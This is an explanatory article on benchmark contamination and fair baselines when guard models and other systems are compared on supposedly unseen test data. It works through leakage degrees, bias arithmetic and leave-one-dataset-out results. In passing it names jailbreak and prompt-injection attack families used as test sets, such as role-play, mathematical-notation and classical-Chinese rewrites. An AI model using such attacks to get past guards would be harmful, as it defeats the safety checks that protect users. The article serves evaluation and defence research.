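# Data leakage and fair baselines when systems are compared on a dataset none is said to have trained on

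## What does it mean that a system never saw the test set?

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Someone who proposes a new method runs it and some existing systems, called baselines, on the same items and reports all the scores. The comparison is useful only if a higher score reflects more of the ability being tested, and a system that was exposed to the items beforehand can score high without having that ability. Researchers therefore often state in their papers that none of the systems trained on the dataset. That statement can be true in one sense and false in another.

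Developers usually divide a dataset in two, fitting their system to the training split and keeping the test split for scoring. They need the test split because a large model can memorize its training examples and score perfectly on them without learning anything that applies to new ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments in which neural networks were trained on images with randomly assigned labels, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks still reached zero error on the training images, but they did no better than chance on new images.

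The split between training and test data works as long as everyone trains on the same training data. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, points out that language models now train on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what a model trained on, and a worse model may score higher just because its training prepared it better for the test. Guard models, which classify the inputs or outputs of an AI system as safe or unsafe, have a similar problem. Their developers combine public safety datasets with private material, and a dataset that one team reserves for testing can easily be another team's training data.

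### Degrees of exposure

Exposure is any contact that a system or its developers had with a benchmark's data before the test. Leakage is exposure that can raise the score without raising the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The distinction matters because exposure can also bring real improvement, as when a guard gets better at recognising threats by training on thousands of them. Contamination is a narrower term for the presence of test items, exact or reworded, in the training data, though *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the word to any leaked information that hints at the correct label of even one test item.

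*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a paper on a Polish guard model, documents nearly every degree of exposure to test data, mostly because the team checked its own training pool of 26,248 texts and published what it found. The degrees are roughly as follows, with two examples from other sources.

1. Test items with their answers. Baszta's training pool contained 899 of the 900 test rows of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark.
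2. Reworded or translated items. At least 27.1% of a Russian test of prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions) overlaps the training data of the guard that Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin present in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), and their English test is a translation of the same items.
3. The dataset's training split. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the training splits of GSM8K and MATH, two benchmarks of mathematics problems, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*.
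4. Other data from the same source. The cyberbullying test KLEJ CBD comes from a corpus called PolEval, and Baszta trained on PolEval data.
5. Practice on the same kind of task, or task familiarity. Baszta's developers generated training prompts in the imperative style of Gadzi Język, a benchmark of harmful Polish requests.
6. Developers' choices made after looking at test scores. Not one of Gadzi Język's 520 prompts was in Baszta's training pool, but the team picked its best model by the score on that benchmark.

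The first degree has a milder form, in which the training data included the test inputs but not the answers. Xu and colleagues call this an input leak, as opposed to an input-output leak, and *DCR* (2025) also treats the two as separate levels. For guard models the difference can be small. All 520 prompts in Gadzi Język are harmful, so a model that recognizes a prompt as coming from that dataset can infer its label.

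It is harder to decide when a training item counts as a reworded test item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count the two as semantic duplicates if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One of their pairs consists of two short programs that flatten a nested list. The programs share little wording and use different methods, but a model that has learned the task from one can do the other. To decide where such cases end, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, ask whether holding the benchmark back would have prevented the exposure. It would have for a paraphrase or a translation, but not for a private medical benchmark that its makers wrote from published case reports. Those reports were already on the web, so the facts behind the items are in every large training corpus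 even if the items themselves stay secret.

Degree six is the only one in which nothing enters the training data. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course handbook, gives the example of a student whose method gets 64% on 100 test items, where an existing method gets 68%, and who then notices a setting to change. Each change and retest raises the chance of mistaking luck for improvement, so the handbook advises using test data once if possible. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred machine learning competitions, comparing the public ranking that entrants could consult as they worked with the final ranking on data used once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is somewhat reassuring in general, but less so for Gadzi Język, where one of the five categories has four positive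 examples in the scored portion, so a single prompt moves that category's detection rate by 25 points.

### Where "zero-shot" draws the line

Authors often call a test zero-shot when they have not trained the system on any part of the test dataset, but they disagree about what counts as a part. In computer vision, the term used to refer to recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, widened it to cover whole datasets that the model had not trained on.

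Forecasting papers differ widely in what they call zero-shot. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that nobody adjusts the model's parameters on the target dataset when forecasting starts. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026) requires that training and test data share no series, segment or time window, and that developers choose between models only by their results on the training side. For example, one public collection for training forecasting models contains all 145,063 web pages from which *When, Not How Much* (2026) drew its traffic data, over the same dates. A model trained on this collection may have seen the very stretches it has to forecast, which the second definition forbids, but it would still be zero-shot under the first.

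Text benchmarks have the same ambiguity about the training split. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues run MTEB, a large benchmark for models that turn text into vectors. In *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), they count a model as exposed to a dataset if it has trained on the dataset's training split, even if it never saw a test item. Górski and colleagues are more lenient. They found 149 of KLEJ CBD's 1,000 test rows in Baszta's training pool, dropped those rows from the test set, and called the result on the other 851 zero-shot, although PolEval data remained in the pool. They warn that their search for exact matches would miss near-duplicates within one corpus. So "zero-shot" in a results table rules out degree one at best, and readers have to check which other degrees it excludes.

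### How exposure biases a comparison

Define the gap as the method's accuracy minus the baseline's, and a system's true accuracy as what it would have scored without the exposure. Then:

observed gap = true gap + (method's inflation − baseline's inflation)

inflation = share of items exposed × accuracy gain on those items

Accuracy is an average over items, so if a tenth of the items each become 20 percentage points more likely to be answered correctly, the average rises by two points. The four cases follow from the signs.

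| Who was exposed | What happens to the observed gap |
|---|---|
| Neither side | It equals the true gap, apart from chance |
| Only the method | It flatters the method |
| Only the baselines | It understates the method; a win is safer than it looks |
| Both sides | It can err in either direction, depending on who gained more |

Authors who say that no system saw the data are claiming the first row, but they can rarely confirm this for any system except their own. Górski and colleagues found no examples from two further Polish benchmarks in their own training data. They could not search the training data of the other guards in the comparison and had to leave the question open for those, so they had established only that the true case was row one or row three.

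Baszta reached an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The team attributed the result to memorisation and left the benchmark out of its comparisons. Had the team included it, the result would have been a plain instance of row two.

Authors have some incentive to find the case in row three. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a competing guard scored a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. Oreshkin and colleagues are in a stronger position because they trained their forecasting models only on simulated series. If any system in their comparison had trained on the test data, it was a baseline, and the contamination could only have made their own models look worse by comparison.

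Oblakov and colleagues give an example of the last row. On the prompts of Aegis-2.0, an English safety dataset, their guard has an F1 score of 0.82, and a baseline, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Nvidia's Nemotron family, has 0.87. At least 21.3% of those prompts overlap their guard's training data. The baseline's training data partly derives from Aegis-2.0 and also overlaps the dataset's test portion. Without knowing how much each guard gained from the overlap, nobody can say whether the five-point difference overstates or understates the real one.

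Memorising a small share of the test set can reverse a result. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the method's true accuracy is 76% while the baseline's is 78%. If the method has memorised a random 10% of the items, it gets all 100 of them right instead of 76. Those 24 extra correct answers raise its score by 2.4 points to 78.4%, so the worse system appears to win by 0.4 points. Memorising a little over 8% of the items would have been enough for a tie. On a test of this size, chance alone can easily shift a score by a point, so a 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that the method is better. A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but the 2.4-point inflation would remain if the method had memorised the same share of the items.

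The size of the inflation in this example depends on the assumption that the memorised items are a random sample. If they were easy items, of which the method would have got 95% right anyway, its score would be inflated by only half a point and the baseline would keep its lead. If they were hard items, of which it would otherwise have got 40% right, the inflation would be six points.

### Why equal exposure need not cancel

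Exposure to the test set can bias a comparison even when every system had it, because seeing the same test items may raise one system's score more than another's. The bracket in the identity contains these inflations.

If the baseline in the example memorises the same 100 items just as thoroughly, it gains the 22 points it was missing on them, and its overall score rises by 2.2 points to 80.2%. The method then trails by 1.8 points instead of 2, because memorisation moves both systems towards the same maximum score. If the baseline instead trains on those items but improves on them by only two points, it scores 78.2% against the method's 78.4%. The worse system again scores higher, even though both systems had the same exposure to the test items.

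Contamination can realistically inflate the scores of different systems by different amounts. Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that distinguished memorising a test item from exploiting it: a model can store an item without its answer changing, and how much the stored item helps depends on how developers fine-tune the model afterwards. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that inflation also varies with model size, and conclude that contamination affects the ranking of models as well as their scores. Guard comparisons routinely set models of under a billion parameters against models of eight billion or more, so there is little reason to expect their scores to be inflated equally.

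The identity also leaves out any gain on the unexposed items. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a language model on duplicates of half the items of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. Scores on the other half improved too, on one set of reasoning problems by as much as on the half it had trained on, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. The identity therefore needs a second term, the share of unexposed items times the gain on them. In the worked example, a one-point gain on the remaining 90% would add 0.9 points and raise the method's score to 79.3%. For a system that trained only on the training split, the first term is zero and all the inflation comes from the second.

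The Russian prompt-injection test illustrates how much exposure a search for matches could miss. It consists entirely of attacks, so its score is the share of attacks caught, and the identity applies exactly (for F1, which is a ratio, it holds only approximately). HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 4 of 4,417 attacks, while the fourteen baselines in the same table caught between 53% and 93%. Roughly 1,200 of the attacks matched its training data. Even if all four misses fell among the other 3,200 or so, the guard caught over 99.8% of those, so the matched items cannot explain its lead. Either the guard is that good at catching such attacks, or it gained from exposure that the search missed, which is plausible because its developers assembled the test set.

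## How do authors argue that a comparison on unseen data is fair?

Few developers search their training data for test items and publish what they find, as the teams behind Baszta and HiveTraceGuard-Pro did. Most give readers a reason, often in a single clause, to believe that the test data was new to every system. In an early example, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) compares Meta's new guard model with two commercial moderation services, OpenAI's moderation API and Google's Perspective API, on ToxicChat, a dataset of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and chatbots. Llama Guard scored 0.626, OpenAI's service 0.588 and Perspective 0.532. The team adds in a parenthesis that "none of the models was trained against" the dataset.

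These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A guard gives each text a probability of being harmful, and its operator picks the threshold above which it raises an alarm. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of harmful texts caught, at one threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but usually raises more false alarms too. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above safe ones without requiring a choice of threshold. Suppose a guard ranks four texts in the order harmful, safe, harmful, safe. Precision is 1 at the first harmful text and 2/3 at the second, which gives an average of 0.83.

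A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC of roughly the share of harmful texts in the dataset. AUPRC is useful for comparing systems on one dataset, but a lower score on another dataset may only mean that harmful texts are rarer there. AUPRC also requires probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guards, uses F1 instead for that reason.

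### What the Llama Guard team could know

Inan and colleagues could be confident about what was in their own fine-tuning data because they had made it. They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model answer them, and asked Meta's red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses) to label the results. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. In a separate experiment they fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat's training split, but they state that the released model is not one of those versions.

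Llama Guard is built on Llama 2, which Meta had trained on far more text than the guard's own training data. Only a search of that text could rule out exposure to ToxicChat, but the dates make exposure unlikely, since Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and ToxicChat in October.

The team could check much less about the two services, because neither company had published everything its service trained on and both could retrain their services at any time. This hardly weakens the team's conclusion, since any training on the test data by the services would only have made Llama Guard's lead look smaller. A false win could have come from Llama Guard itself having trained on that data, and the team knew most about Llama Guard's training.

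The paper's other two test sets show how much the result depends on whose data the test uses.

| Prompts to classify | Relation to the systems | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set | Random quarter of the collection that Llama Guard trained on | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| ToxicChat | From a third party | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |
| OpenAI's test set | Similar to the OpenAI API's training data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |

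Llama Guard leads OpenAI's service by 0.181 on Meta's data and by 0.038 on ToxicChat, and trails it by 0.009 on OpenAI's data. These differences can arise without either system having memorised anything, because each company's test set resembles its own training data and follows its own definition of harm. Perspective, which has no dataset of its own in the comparison, comes last on all three. ToxicChat is the most informative dataset for comparing Llama Guard with OpenAI's service, and Llama Guard's lead there is about a fifth of its lead on Meta's data.

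A little information about OpenAI's data was enough to move Llama Guard ahead of OpenAI's own service on OpenAI's test set. When Inan and colleagues added two to four examples of each category of harm to Llama Guard's prompt, without further training, its score rose from 0.847 to 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's service.

### A bare statement

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *AEGIS* that they did not fine-tune a family of Nvidia guards on ToxicChat or OpenAI's test set. Their claim is narrower than Meta's because it covers only the models whose fine-tuning they controlled. They also excluded from the comparison some rival methods that had used samples from these two benchmarks to generate training data.

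If authors state without evidence that no system in the comparison was trained on the dataset, the claim is only as reliable as their knowledge of those systems. Readers can accept it for the authors' own fine-tuning data, but have less reason to accept it for a base model or a competitor's service. The argument for fairness also assumes that a system not trained on the dataset gained nothing from contact with it in other ways.

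One comparison in *AEGIS* avoids much of this difficulty because it is between Llama Guard and two versions of it that Nvidia's team trained further on 11,000 examples of its own. The new versions share all of the original's training data, and the team knew everything that it had added. On ToxicChat, the further training raised AUPRC from 0.664 to 0.699 in one version and 0.703 in the other. Any earlier exposure to the test data may not affect the original and the new versions equally, but this comparison is still much safer than one between guards with unrelated and partly secret training data.

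The comparison with the commercial services is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues copied the services' scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI's test set from the Llama Guard paper, so they also relied on its assumption about the services' training data. They reran Llama Guard and got 0.664 on ToxicChat, where Meta had reported 0.626. One difference was that their prompt listed Llama Guard's own categories of harm instead of ToxicChat's. The 0.038 gap between the two scores equals Llama Guard's original lead over OpenAI's service, so a lead of that size could depend on details of the set-up even if no system had seen ToxicChat.

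Some papers report a check for overlap between training and test data. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) introduces DuoGuard, a small guard model that its developers trained on about two million examples from public safety datasets, plus synthetic ones. They report that the public data "was decontaminated to ensure no overlap with test data". This is better than an assurance without a check, but how much better depends on how closely two texts had to match before the developers removed one. DuoGuard beats the much larger Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 70.1 against 54.0, and loses to it on OpenAI's test set, with 70.8 against 79.0. The decontamination makes it less likely that DuoGuard won on ToxicChat by memorising test items, but related training data may still have helped, because removing test items leaves any other examples from the same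 datasets in place.

### Data newer than the models

Authors can also argue that a test is too recent for anyone to have trained on it. Ghosh and colleagues describe one of their benchmarks, the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, as "very recently released". This argument applies even to closed systems, since no company can train on text that does not exist yet.

The argument that the test data is unseen holds only if every system's training ended before the test items existed. The benchmark's release date is a poor substitute for the date the items were written, because its makers may have assembled it from older texts. For a commercial service, authors also need to know which version they tested and when. Ghosh and colleagues took their SimpleSafetyTests scores for Perspective and GPT-4 from the paper that introduced the benchmark. This counts in the comparison's favour, because the benchmark's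 makers ran those systems before publishing the prompts.

Using a recent dataset offers less protection against leakage through the authors' own choices, since they may have had the dataset while they were still making decisions about their system. New items can also closely resemble old ones, which is one of the difficulties with tests by date in general.

### Private traffic

Authors have a stronger case when their data has never been public. The Chinese company Sangfor sells a guard that screens traffic to its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds attacks the guard has missed, generates training data about them and retrains the guard. The researchers tested the system on six threats that the guard had missed between April and June 2026, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese and false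 claims about which country owns a territory. They built the test sets mostly from customers' traffic and call them "unseen by all models we evaluate".

For most of the baselines, the claim that the systems had not trained on the test data is about as well supported as it can be, because the traffic was private and the eight guards with fixed weights all came out before April 2026. For Sangfor's own guard, the claim is true only of the test items. For each threat, the team gave language models a description and at least 30 examples, which it kept out of the test set. The models then wrote about 4,000 training texts on that threat, and Sangfor's guard trained on roughly 50 to 70% of them, while the eight fixed baselines had no such training.

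This extra training appears to explain most of the result. Before it, Sangfor's guard scored below the best fixed baseline on all six threats. Afterwards, it beat every fixed baseline on all six. This is good evidence that the retraining works, which is what Ming and colleagues mainly wanted to show. But the other guards might have improved as much with the same data, so the result is weak evidence that Sangfor's guard is generally better.

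Ming and colleagues did give the data to one baseline, AdaptiveGuard, which retrains a guard when it detects unusual inputs. It detected nothing unusual about two of the threats and never adapted to them, but for the other four it received the whole batch of generated texts. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, Sangfor's guard leads the best fixed baseline by 18.7 points of F1, but leads AdaptiveGuard by only 4.5. On harmful requests framed as role-play, the leads are 11.3 and 3.4 points. On requests for help with gambling, they are closer, at about 14 and 12 points. So part of the advantage over the fixed baselines comes from the data, and part seems to come from how Sangfor's system uses it.

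Two other features of the test favour Sangfor's guard. Ming and colleagues say that current guards struggle with the six threats, so the comparison concentrates on the baselines' weaknesses. Sangfor also deploys a retrained guard only once it reaches an F1 of 95 on the new threat. The scores they quote when discussing this rule match those in their results table, so they apparently used the test sets to decide whether a guard needed more training.

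They also ran a check that depends less on their own traffic, by reproducing three published attacks.

| Reproduced attack | Year of publication | Sangfor's guard (F1) | Best fixed baseline (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (role-play) | 2023 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| LogicBreak (mathematical notation) | 2025 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| CC-BOS (classical Chinese) | 2026 | 94.0 | 79.4 |

Sangfor's guard has large leads on private traffic, but they almost disappear for role-play and mathematical notation. The guard may have adapted to peculiarities of its own customers' traffic, or the baselines may have trained on examples of the published attacks. The baselines do best on the oldest attack and worst on the newest, which fits the second explanation, but three attacks are too few to confirm it.

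Ming and colleagues have since released all nine test sets, so others can check the results, but later papers cannot assume the sets are unseen. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a Thai legal benchmark, points out that developers can train on any test set once it is public.

### Added benchmarks from unrelated sources

If authors know that some baselines have an advantage on one benchmark, they can add benchmarks on which no system should have one. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing ways of training language models to reflect the values of particular cultures. One of its benchmarks compares a model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with the answers of people in a given country. Three of the baselines are built on the same survey. CultureLLM, for example, generates its training data from 50 of the survey's questions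 and people's answers to them.

Yao and colleagues argue that removing the survey from these baselines would turn them into different methods. They therefore kept the benchmark based on the survey but removed the survey's questions from a second benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, which left only questions from another opinion survey. They also added two benchmarks in other formats. CulturalBench has multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge, and Prism requires open-ended answers to questions from real conversations. They argue that leakage cannot explain CAReDiO's gains, because the three survey-based baselines do well only on the survey while CAReDiO gains most elsewhere.

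The results support the conclusion about CAReDiO better than they support the claim about the baselines. The table gives scores with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. "Role-play" means the researchers only instructed the model to answer as someone from the country in question. Prism ratings run from 1 to 5, and CulturalBench scores are for its easier version.

| Training method | World Values Survey | GlobalOpinionQA | CulturalBench | Prism |
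|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 53.3 | 72.0 | 2.10 |
| Role-play | 65.0 | 55.8 | 72.4 | 3.36 |
| CultureLLM | 65.5 | 57.1 | 71.8 | 3.12 |
| CulturePark | 57.8 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 3.11 |
| CultureSPA | 62.0 | 52.8 | 70.9 | 3.11 |
| CAReDiO | 65.3 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 3.87 |

CAReDiO beats all three survey-based baselines on both added benchmarks. But of the three, only CultureLLM beats role-play on the survey itself, and only by half a point. CulturePark scores lower on the survey than the model with no cultural training. On GlobalOpinionQA, CultureLLM and CulturePark still score slightly higher than CAReDiO, even though Yao and colleagues had removed the survey's questions. Exposure to a benchmark's source material evidently does not guarantee a higher score, and authors who assume it does may misjudge which systems have the advantage.

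The added benchmarks also have to be neutral towards the authors' own method. Yao and colleagues say that they used only demographic profiles from the World Values Survey, and none of its questions or answers. However, they generated training questions from a list that includes the survey's topics, and one of their question formats imitates such surveys. CAReDiO was therefore also trained on some survey-style tasks. Its training may also have prepared it better than the survey-based baselines for Prism, where its lead is clearest, because its training examples are three to four times as long as theirs and include open-ended questions. This makes Prism a less neutral test than its unrelated source suggests, though not a bad one.

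### Training on the benchmark's own training split

Some developers train a guard on a benchmark's training split, then compare it on the test split with guards that may never have trained on that dataset. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard for text and images partly on the training splits of ToxicChat, Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, and tested it on those four datasets and several others. The baselines include Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter successor to Meta's first guard. The F1 scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL at detecting harmful text prompts.

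| Benchmark | GuardReasoner-VL trained on its training split | GuardReasoner-VL | Llama Guard 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 76.5 | 53.1 | +23.4 |
| Aegis | Yes | 90.1 | 71.4 | +18.7 |
| WildGuard | Yes | 88.4 | 76.2 | +12.2 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 99.0 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| HarmBench | No | 98.3 | 98.9 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 71.0 | 79.7 | −8.7 |

GuardReasoner-VL wins on every dataset whose training split it used and loses on the other three, although two of those losses are tiny. This pattern suggests a strong effect of exposure, but other results in the paper make that less certain. One of Nvidia's guards, which Ghosh and colleagues did not fine-tune on ToxicChat, gets 73.0 there, only 3.5 points behind GuardReasoner-VL. A guard can therefore achieve most of GuardReasoner-VL's 23-point lead over Llama Guard 3 without ToxicChat's training split.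 Some of that lead may reflect different definitions of harm, since *CourtGuard* (2026) audited ToxicChat and found that guards often disagree with its labels because they follow different policies. When judging chatbots' responses, GuardReasoner-VL also beats Llama Guard 3 on all five text benchmarks, including three whose training splits it had not used.

Liu and colleagues list their training data in the main text, and an appendix describes what some of the baselines trained on. But the results tables do not mark which guards trained on which datasets, and the averages combine both kinds of benchmark. A reader who looks only at the tables could not notice the pattern above.

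*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise discloses the overlap in its text. The guard's developers used ToxicChat, WildGuard, HarmBench and OpenAI's moderation dataset "for testing and training". This is legitimate if they kept the test items out of the training data, but a guard that was not trained on these datasets would start at a disadvantage.

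In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues at Roblox (2025) trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on data from Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, and describe ToxicChat, SafeRLHF, XSTest and HarmBench as out-of-domain. Their main claim is that the guard sets new records on ToxicChat and BeaverTails. The ToxicChat record is more impressive because the guard had trained on data from BeaverTails. But a dataset that is out-of-domain for Roblox Guard may be in-domain for a baseline, as ToxicChat is for GuardReasoner-VL, so a table that fully marked which datasets are out-of-domain would need a label for every pair of guard and dataset.

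## What does a held-out split establish, and what does it miss?

Roblox's team could call ToxicChat out-of-domain because it had kept the whole dataset out of training. Developers can also hold out random items, all items from certain sources or authors, or everything after a certain date. Each method provides test items that the system did not train on, but a good score means something different in each case.

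| What developers hold out | What a good score supports | What can still inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | Ability on more items from the same collection | Near-copies, shared templates, quirks of the collection |
| All items from some sources or authors | Ability on new sources within the collection | The collection's format and labelling habits |
| A whole dataset | Ability on data that other people collected | Items that datasets share, and the base model's own training data |
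| Everything after a date | Ability on later data | Old material in new items, and wrong dates |

If a system gets 80% of 1,000 randomly held-out items right, and its developers tested it only once, its accuracy on the whole collection is probably within 2.5 percentage points of that. But this estimate applies only to that collection. For example, Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own data mostly disappeared on ToxicChat.

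Even within one collection, a random split can make a test too easy. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 100 groups of ten rewordings, and developers randomly take a fifth of the prompts for testing. The chance that none of the other nine rewordings of a given test prompt are in the training data is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The score then predicts how the system will do on further rewordings of familiar prompts, but gives little evidence of how it will do on new ones. Developers can avoid this by keeping each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, which is the purpose of splitting by source or author. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluating language technology, and its list of recurring concerns includes dependencies between training and test data and rankings that change when researchers redraw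 the split.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the choice of split matters for simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, then ran each prompt through a language model and recorded the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers, at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression learned a weight for each number, and the weighted sum indicates how likely the prompt is to be malicious.

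Fomin scored these classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the pool is used in turn to test a classifier trained on the other four fifths. The AUC in this test was 0.996 with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the language model. On the official test splits of six of the datasets, it was 0.997.

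Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, so there were 17 rounds instead of 18. The AUC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912, which means the classifier put about one pair of prompts in 11 in the wrong order, compared with one in 250 in cross-validation.

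The gap between cross-validation and LODO was 8.4 points for Llama, 8.0 for Google's Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models from Alibaba. The ranking also changed. The Llama classifier came last in cross-validation, though all four were within 0.003 of each other. Under LODO it came second, more than 0.06 ahead of both Qwen classifiers. Fomin chose each model's activation layer by its LODO accuracy, which would, if anything, have made the gaps look smaller.

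The six datasets with official test splits show how uneven the effect is. The figures are accuracies for the Llama classifier.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test split | Whole dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
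| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the dataset, so small gaps between them could be due to chance. Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, and its gap is equal to about three prompts.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the threat

One likely reason for the gap is that, as with Gadzi Język, a classifier can infer a prompt's label by recognising its dataset. Enron, for example, consists entirely of benign office emails. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name a prompt's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations, which the main classifier used, and 96.6% of the time after Fomin converted the activations into a larger set of more interpretable features.

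Knowing which dataset a prompt came from helps a lot in classifying it, because six of the 17 datasets in this pool contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. The sizes and class shares that Fomin lists imply that a classifier that could only identify the dataset, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right on about 90% of the prompts. This works in cross-validation, where every dataset is also in the training data, but not under LODO, where the test dataset is left out of training.

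Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap. On five datasets with a real mixture of both classes, accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them benign. Prompts in a left-out benign dataset could therefore still have copies in the training data, and removing those copies would probably widen the gap.

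To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out a dataset:

retention of a feature = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight in the full classifier)

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, as it was for 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights. The count depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 7 at a threshold of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

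Removing all 14 of these shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, when it should have risen if those directions had carried only irrelevant information. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The classifier seems to use some of the same information to recognise datasets and to recognise threats, which makes it hard to remove the dataset information without making threat detection worse. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised LODO accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

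### What a drop on a left-out dataset can mean

A classifier's score can drop under LODO because the original test had leakage, because the left-out dataset contains different content that the classifier never had a chance to learn, or because that dataset was labelled by a different rule. Suppose a classifier has perfectly learned the rule behind its training data, but the makers of the left-out dataset would label one prompt in eight differently. Even without leakage, its score will drop 12.5 points to 87.5%, as large a drop as the one on Fomin's mixed datasets.

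LODO alone cannot separate these explanations, though some of Fomin's other results suggest that content matters a lot. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plainly harmful requests. Average accuracy on this category was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. Training on one evidently helped with the other, but it is unclear whether this help came from real learning or familiarity with a style. Even with that help, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

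Researchers could test the labelling explanation by relabelling a sample of the left-out dataset using the rule behind the training data. If the score recovered, the original labels caused the drop. Converting all labels to the same format does not ensure that they follow the same rule. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) converts the annotations of 13 safety datasets into a single label for whether a guard should flag the text. This makes the scores easy to combine, but the original annotators may still have disagreed about what deserves a flag.

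Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft used LODO to test models that predict whether a guard's decision is correct. Their results also depended on which dataset they left out. Their best method beat the policy of always trusting the guard on 11 of the 13 datasets for IBM's Granite Guardian, but on only six for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

That method also has a limitation common in LODO studies, because LODO controls only the data that researchers add themselves. The method gives GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples, none from the left-out dataset, and asks for a verdict. But all 13 datasets are public, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on any of them. Fomin's classifiers are likewise built on language models whose training data Fomin did not choose.

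The same three explanations apply when researchers write new prompts instead of holding out existing ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts were also written in a different style, and Young accepts that the drop does not prove contamination.

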